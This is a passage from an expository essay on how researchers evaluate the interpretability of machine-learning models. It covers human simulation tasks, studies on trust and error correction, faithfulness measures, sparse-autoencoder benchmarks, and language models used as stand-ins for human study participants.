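in seconds of a reader's time. Under this penalty, a training procedure would add five lines to avoid one chunk. Lage and colleagues don't propose such a formula, and the coefficients come from separate experiments on small, artificial rule sets, so the exact exchange rate shouldn't be taken seriously. But it is the kind of proxy that their method could eventually support, with weights based on what people did.

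Lage and colleagues criticize the penalty on overlap between rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues used to train decision sets, along with penalties on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. Lage and colleagues treat penalizing overlap as equivalent to penalizing repeated terms, the factor that mattered least. They suggest that researchers focus more on length and on whether and how a model introduces new concepts.

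They aren't quite equivalent, though. Lakkaraju and colleagues define overlap by the cases that two rules cover:

$$\text{overlap}(r, r') = \text{cover}(r) \cap \text{cover}(r')$$

where $\text{cover}(r)$ is the set of data points that satisfy the conditions of rule $r$. The first two rules in the alien example share "windy" and "weekend", but they don't overlap unless an alien can be laughing and calm at the same time. Conversely, a rule for windy days and a rule for laughing aliens share no terms, but both apply to an alien that is laughing on a windy day. If they recommend different things, the model needs a way to break the tie, and a reader who doesn't know it can't predict the output. Lakkaraju and colleagues penalize overlap largely for this reason. The 2019 experiments didn't vary the number of such conflicts, so they are weak evidence against the penalty. The penalty on the number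 of conditions might even gain some support from the chunk results, if long conditions were part of what made chunks slow.

Recent work on rule-based models still relies on a mixture of tested and untested proxies. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) evaluates interpretability by the total number of terms in a model and the share of them that involve only one condition. *TT-Sparse* (2026) bases its complexity limit of 50 for rule sets on studies with human subjects, which is closer to the validated proxies that Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) argues that the mental work of tracing a prediction depends on how many rules apply at once. That is plausible for the models it discusses, because they add up the contributions of all the rules that apply and a reader has to follow every one. Overlapping rules could therefore make these models harder to follow even if repeated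 terms were harmless in the alien experiments.

### Cheaper experiments

Since the three tasks ranked the kinds of complexity in the same order, Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to measure how easily people can simulate a model could use forward simulation alone. It is generally the quickest of the three tasks and produces fewer errors than the counterfactual task. They raise the further possibility of simply asking people how hard a model is to use, since the ratings followed the response times.

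Lage and colleagues are more cautious about the ratings because of how they paid participants. Everyone got $3 however long they took. The average time was 19.4 minutes, or about $9.30 an hour, while someone who finished in 15 minutes earned $12 an hour. People may therefore have disliked the slow questions because those questions lowered their hourly pay. If so, ratings might not track response times among doctors on a salary. Lage and colleagues recommend checking this before anyone relies on ratings.

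They also doubt whether Mechanical Turk is the right place to test models meant for experts, because more than half of their recruits failed to qualify. Other interfaces might change the results. In the pilots, presenting the rules as paragraphs or putting the conclusion before the condition affected speed and accuracy, and the team kept the layout that worked best. It is still unclear whether the findings extend to other kinds of model.

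The larger gap is between predicting what a model will recommend to an alien and using a model to make a decision. Participants don't judge whether a rule is wrong in any of the three tasks. Lage and colleagues leave to future work the question of how performance on these tasks relates to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model. Buçinca and colleagues later tested whether results from simplified tasks carry over to decisions people make with an AI system's help.

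## Whether simple human tests predict real use

Forward simulation is a useful shortcut only if the explanations that do well on it also help people make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same types of explanation both ways. By "proxy tasks" they mean simplified tasks for people, including forward simulation, not computed proxies such as a node count. They cite the 2019 decision-set experiments as an example and thank Lage for feedback.

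### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four other meals the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly. On one plate, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

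The researchers told one group of 183 people how much fat each meal contained and asked them to predict the AI's answer. A second group of 102 judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust in it (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
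| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the version with examples, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The differences in trust were statistically significant, and so was the 15-point gap when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

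They suspect the reversal has to do with effort. Participants who have to predict the AI must work through the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them pay attention to the explanations, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

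This is strong evidence against choosing explanations by how much people trust or like them. It is less direct evidence about Lage and colleagues' suggestion that researchers might simply ask people how hard a model is to use, because difficulty is different from trust, and Buçinca and colleagues report no response times to compare with difficulty ratings.

The evidence against forward simulation is weaker. It showed no difference between the explanations, but overall accuracy on the real decisions didn't differ significantly either. It didn't capture how people handled the AI's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. This version of the task was also odd because participants knew the true fat content. Anyone who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, while participants matched it 64% of the time.

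People doing the prediction task even gave better ratings to the explanation that helped the other group catch mistakes: they preferred the examples and found them less demanding. With only one pair of explanations, either a match or a mismatch could easily be luck.

### Easy to predict, hard to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, provide better evidence that people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions themselves were the same in nearly every case, so any differences in behavior came from the presentation. The two-feature formula was

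$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} + c$$

in dollars, where $c$ is a constant.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw this formula predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. So sparsity helped people simulate a visible model, which fits the usual assumption.

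It didn't make them follow the model's advice more closely. On ordinary apartments, people's own estimates strayed about as far from the visible two-feature model as from the hidden eight-feature one. They would have done better to copy either model, since both were more accurate than they were. The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model after seeing its prediction:

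$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at \$1.0 million, sees a prediction of \$1.4 million and moves to \$1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between the two models.

To see whether people would catch a mistake, the team included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it, at \$700,000 more than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

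The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people had priced every apartment before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a display full of coefficients distracts people from an apartment's unusual features. In the fourth experiment they showed some participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when there was no warning, but seeing it made no significant difference when there was one. This experiment left out the forward simulation step, so people can't have done worse because they anchored on their own guess about the model.

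Forward simulation partly predicted how well people used the models in these experiments. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to simulate, and people who used it also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. But a designer who picked the model that people simulated best would have chosen the visible two-feature one, and in the fourth experiment, people who saw that model's formula corrected its mistakes less than people who didn't.

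The participants were laypeople and the models were linear formulas, so the result may not apply to doctors reading if-then rules. But it is still a counterexample to the idea that people can easily correct a model they can easily simulate.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Another objection is that an explanation may do well with people because it is convincing, even if it misdescribes the model. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. If users favor explanations that agree with what they already believe, those explanations will score well in user tests, and researchers will imitate the methods that produced them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well.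 In the pneumonia project, for example, an explanation that left out the asthma rule might have seemed more sensible to doctors than one that included it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users aren't evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So an unfaithful explanation can score well even in an application-grounded evaluation.

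Forward simulation partly avoids this objection because researchers score each answer against the model's actual output. If an explanation left out the asthma rule, participants would predict "high risk" for asthmatic patients, the model would output "low risk", and the explanation would score badly. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation as a way to measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. The objection also hardly applies to the alien experiments, where the rules were the model and so couldn't misrepresent it. It applies more to the neural-network version of the 2018 search, which rewarded fast answers about an imitation of the network.

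An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing its reasoning. To infer the reasoning from the outputs, researchers have to assume that two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but don't defend it. Suppose that every asthmatic patient in a test is under 40 and every other patient is 40 or older. An explanation that cites youth and one that cites asthma would then lead people to the same predictions, and both would get perfect scores. The difference would show only if the test included a patient such as a 70-year-old with asthma.

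Something similar happened in an experiment with 200 people by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw line charts and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. A highlighted region was meant to show which part of the chart the AI had used. The researchers had built the AI, so they could set the share of the highlighting that overlapped with the true region to exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practiced on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

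Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. This was an exploratory analysis, but one clear case is enough to show that a good forward simulation score doesn't guarantee a correct understanding. People's ratings were also a poor guide, because they correlated with prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and users normally can't tell whether it is.

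### The case for computed measures

A computer can test whether an explanation is faithful more directly than a person can. In an erasure test, researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and run the model again. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being negative, and the explanation highlights "dull" and "wooden". If deleting those two words lowers the figure to 40%, they mattered to the prediction. If the model still outputs 88% when given only those words, they were nearly sufficient for it.

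Computed measures are also cheap and repeatable, whereas cost kept Lage's team from using crowd workers in the 2018 search. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 systems on eight measures. They required every measure to give the same result each time and the whole set to take no more than two hours per system. At that speed, a researcher can test a change and revise it the same day. Few user studies allow that, and a second group of participants might give different results.

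Herman proposes that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can in a given form, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and score it by computer. They would then simplify it, perhaps to ten levels, and test it on people to find out how much simplification is worthwhile. This would reserve expensive human experiments for the question that needs them, and make it obvious how much faithfulness each simplification loses.

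This proposal's weakness is that a gain in computed faithfulness may make no difference to users. In the line-chart experiment, people predicted the AI less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%, but their accuracy did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Baer and colleagues also note that the results of erasure tests depend on how researchers alter the input, and that different measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

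A complete list of a neural network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but a doctor couldn't use it. Computed tests can rule out explanations that misdescribe the model, which is a serious advantage over ratings. Someone still has to find out whether people can use the rest.

### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Suh and colleagues found that 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts suggested human evaluation hadn't done any. Of those that had, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many relied on questions such as whether participants thought the method was explainable, or more explainable than an obviously worse alternative. The answers are close to the ratings of trust and preference that reversed in the meal experiments, so the share of papers with useful human evidence is even smaller than the small share with any.

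Proxies remain common in research on language models as well. Sparse autoencoders, the systems that SAEBench compares, break a language model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

where $x$ is the original activity, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction from the features, and $h$ lists how active each feature is. The second term is a regularizer that favors sparsity. Researchers usually call one autoencoder better than another if it reconstructs the activity more accurately at the same level of sparsity.

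Scoring an autoencoder on sparsity can reward the wrong features. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can score better on sparsity by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, because a text about pigs then activates only one of them. Anyone who used the second feature to find texts about mammals would miss the ones about pigs.

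Karvonen and colleagues found that the usual scores don't reliably predict performance on other measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of generality, was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction for a given sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight measures within the usual range of sparsity. For one of these measures, researchers start with a classifier meant to recognize people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender. They switch off the features related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.

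Karvonen and colleagues used other computed measures to show that sparsity and reconstruction are weak proxies. This is good evidence against judging autoencoders by those two measures alone, but it doesn't show that researchers need to test them on people. If the goal is to remove a bias from a classifier, a computer can check whether the bias is gone. The case for human tests is stronger when the goal is for a person to understand a feature. For that goal, SAEBench has a language model read a description of a feature and predict which passages will activate it, which amounts to forward simulation without a human.

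### Language models in place of people

Other researchers have used language models the same way to compare explanations of classifiers. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a language model sees examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts its output on new texts. The team ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about \$7. They got consistent rankings of explanation methods, but describe the approach as an approximation that doesn't replace studies with people.

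A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found a serious problem with it. Language models given only a description of the task and the names of the classes still matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. The classifier was right on exactly half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the language models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts led both to the wrong answer. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly.

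In one comparison, an explanation associated the class "dentist" with terms like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Both got the same average score, 0.712, on a task that included dentists, physicians and surgeons, so the test didn't measure much about the explanations.

Lage's team avoided the human version of this problem by asking about aliens, whose tastes nobody could know in advance. The equivalent for language models is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0". But then an explanation can score well just by revealing which label stands for which class. When Poché and colleagues added a sham explanation that did only this, it beat all the real methods. Their simulators were fairly small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The sham explanation could fool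 human participants too, so it is a useful control for any forward simulation experiment.

None of this work on simulators included new human participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, did compare language models with people, by giving 14 models adapted versions of five published user studies. The tasks were broader than forward simulation, and included improving a classifier and learning to estimate blood alcohol levels. The researchers asked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They give a condition under which the order of two explanations $i$ and $j$ is certain to survive:

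$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In the blood alcohol study, people scored 63.6% on average with one kind of explanation and 61.4% with another, a gap of 2.2 points. A language model that estimated both scores 20 points too high would still rank the explanations correctly, but one that overestimated the lower score by three points more than the higher one would reverse the ranking. Language models are therefore most likely to be wrong about close comparisons, which also require the most human participants to settle.

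The results were generally positive. In the study on improving a classifier, which had originally tested 70 healthcare professionals, 12 of the 14 language models ranked the explanations in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking. But there were only three explanations to rank, so a random order would have correlated positively half the time, and the correlation was clearly above zero for only five models. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user testing.

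Language models may simulate people least reliably where behavior depends on attention. The results of the meal and apartment experiments depended partly on what participants skipped or overlooked, and a language model may not skip the same things. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones on tasks that didn't involve explanations. The simulated users provided more information up front, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the AI system higher than people did.
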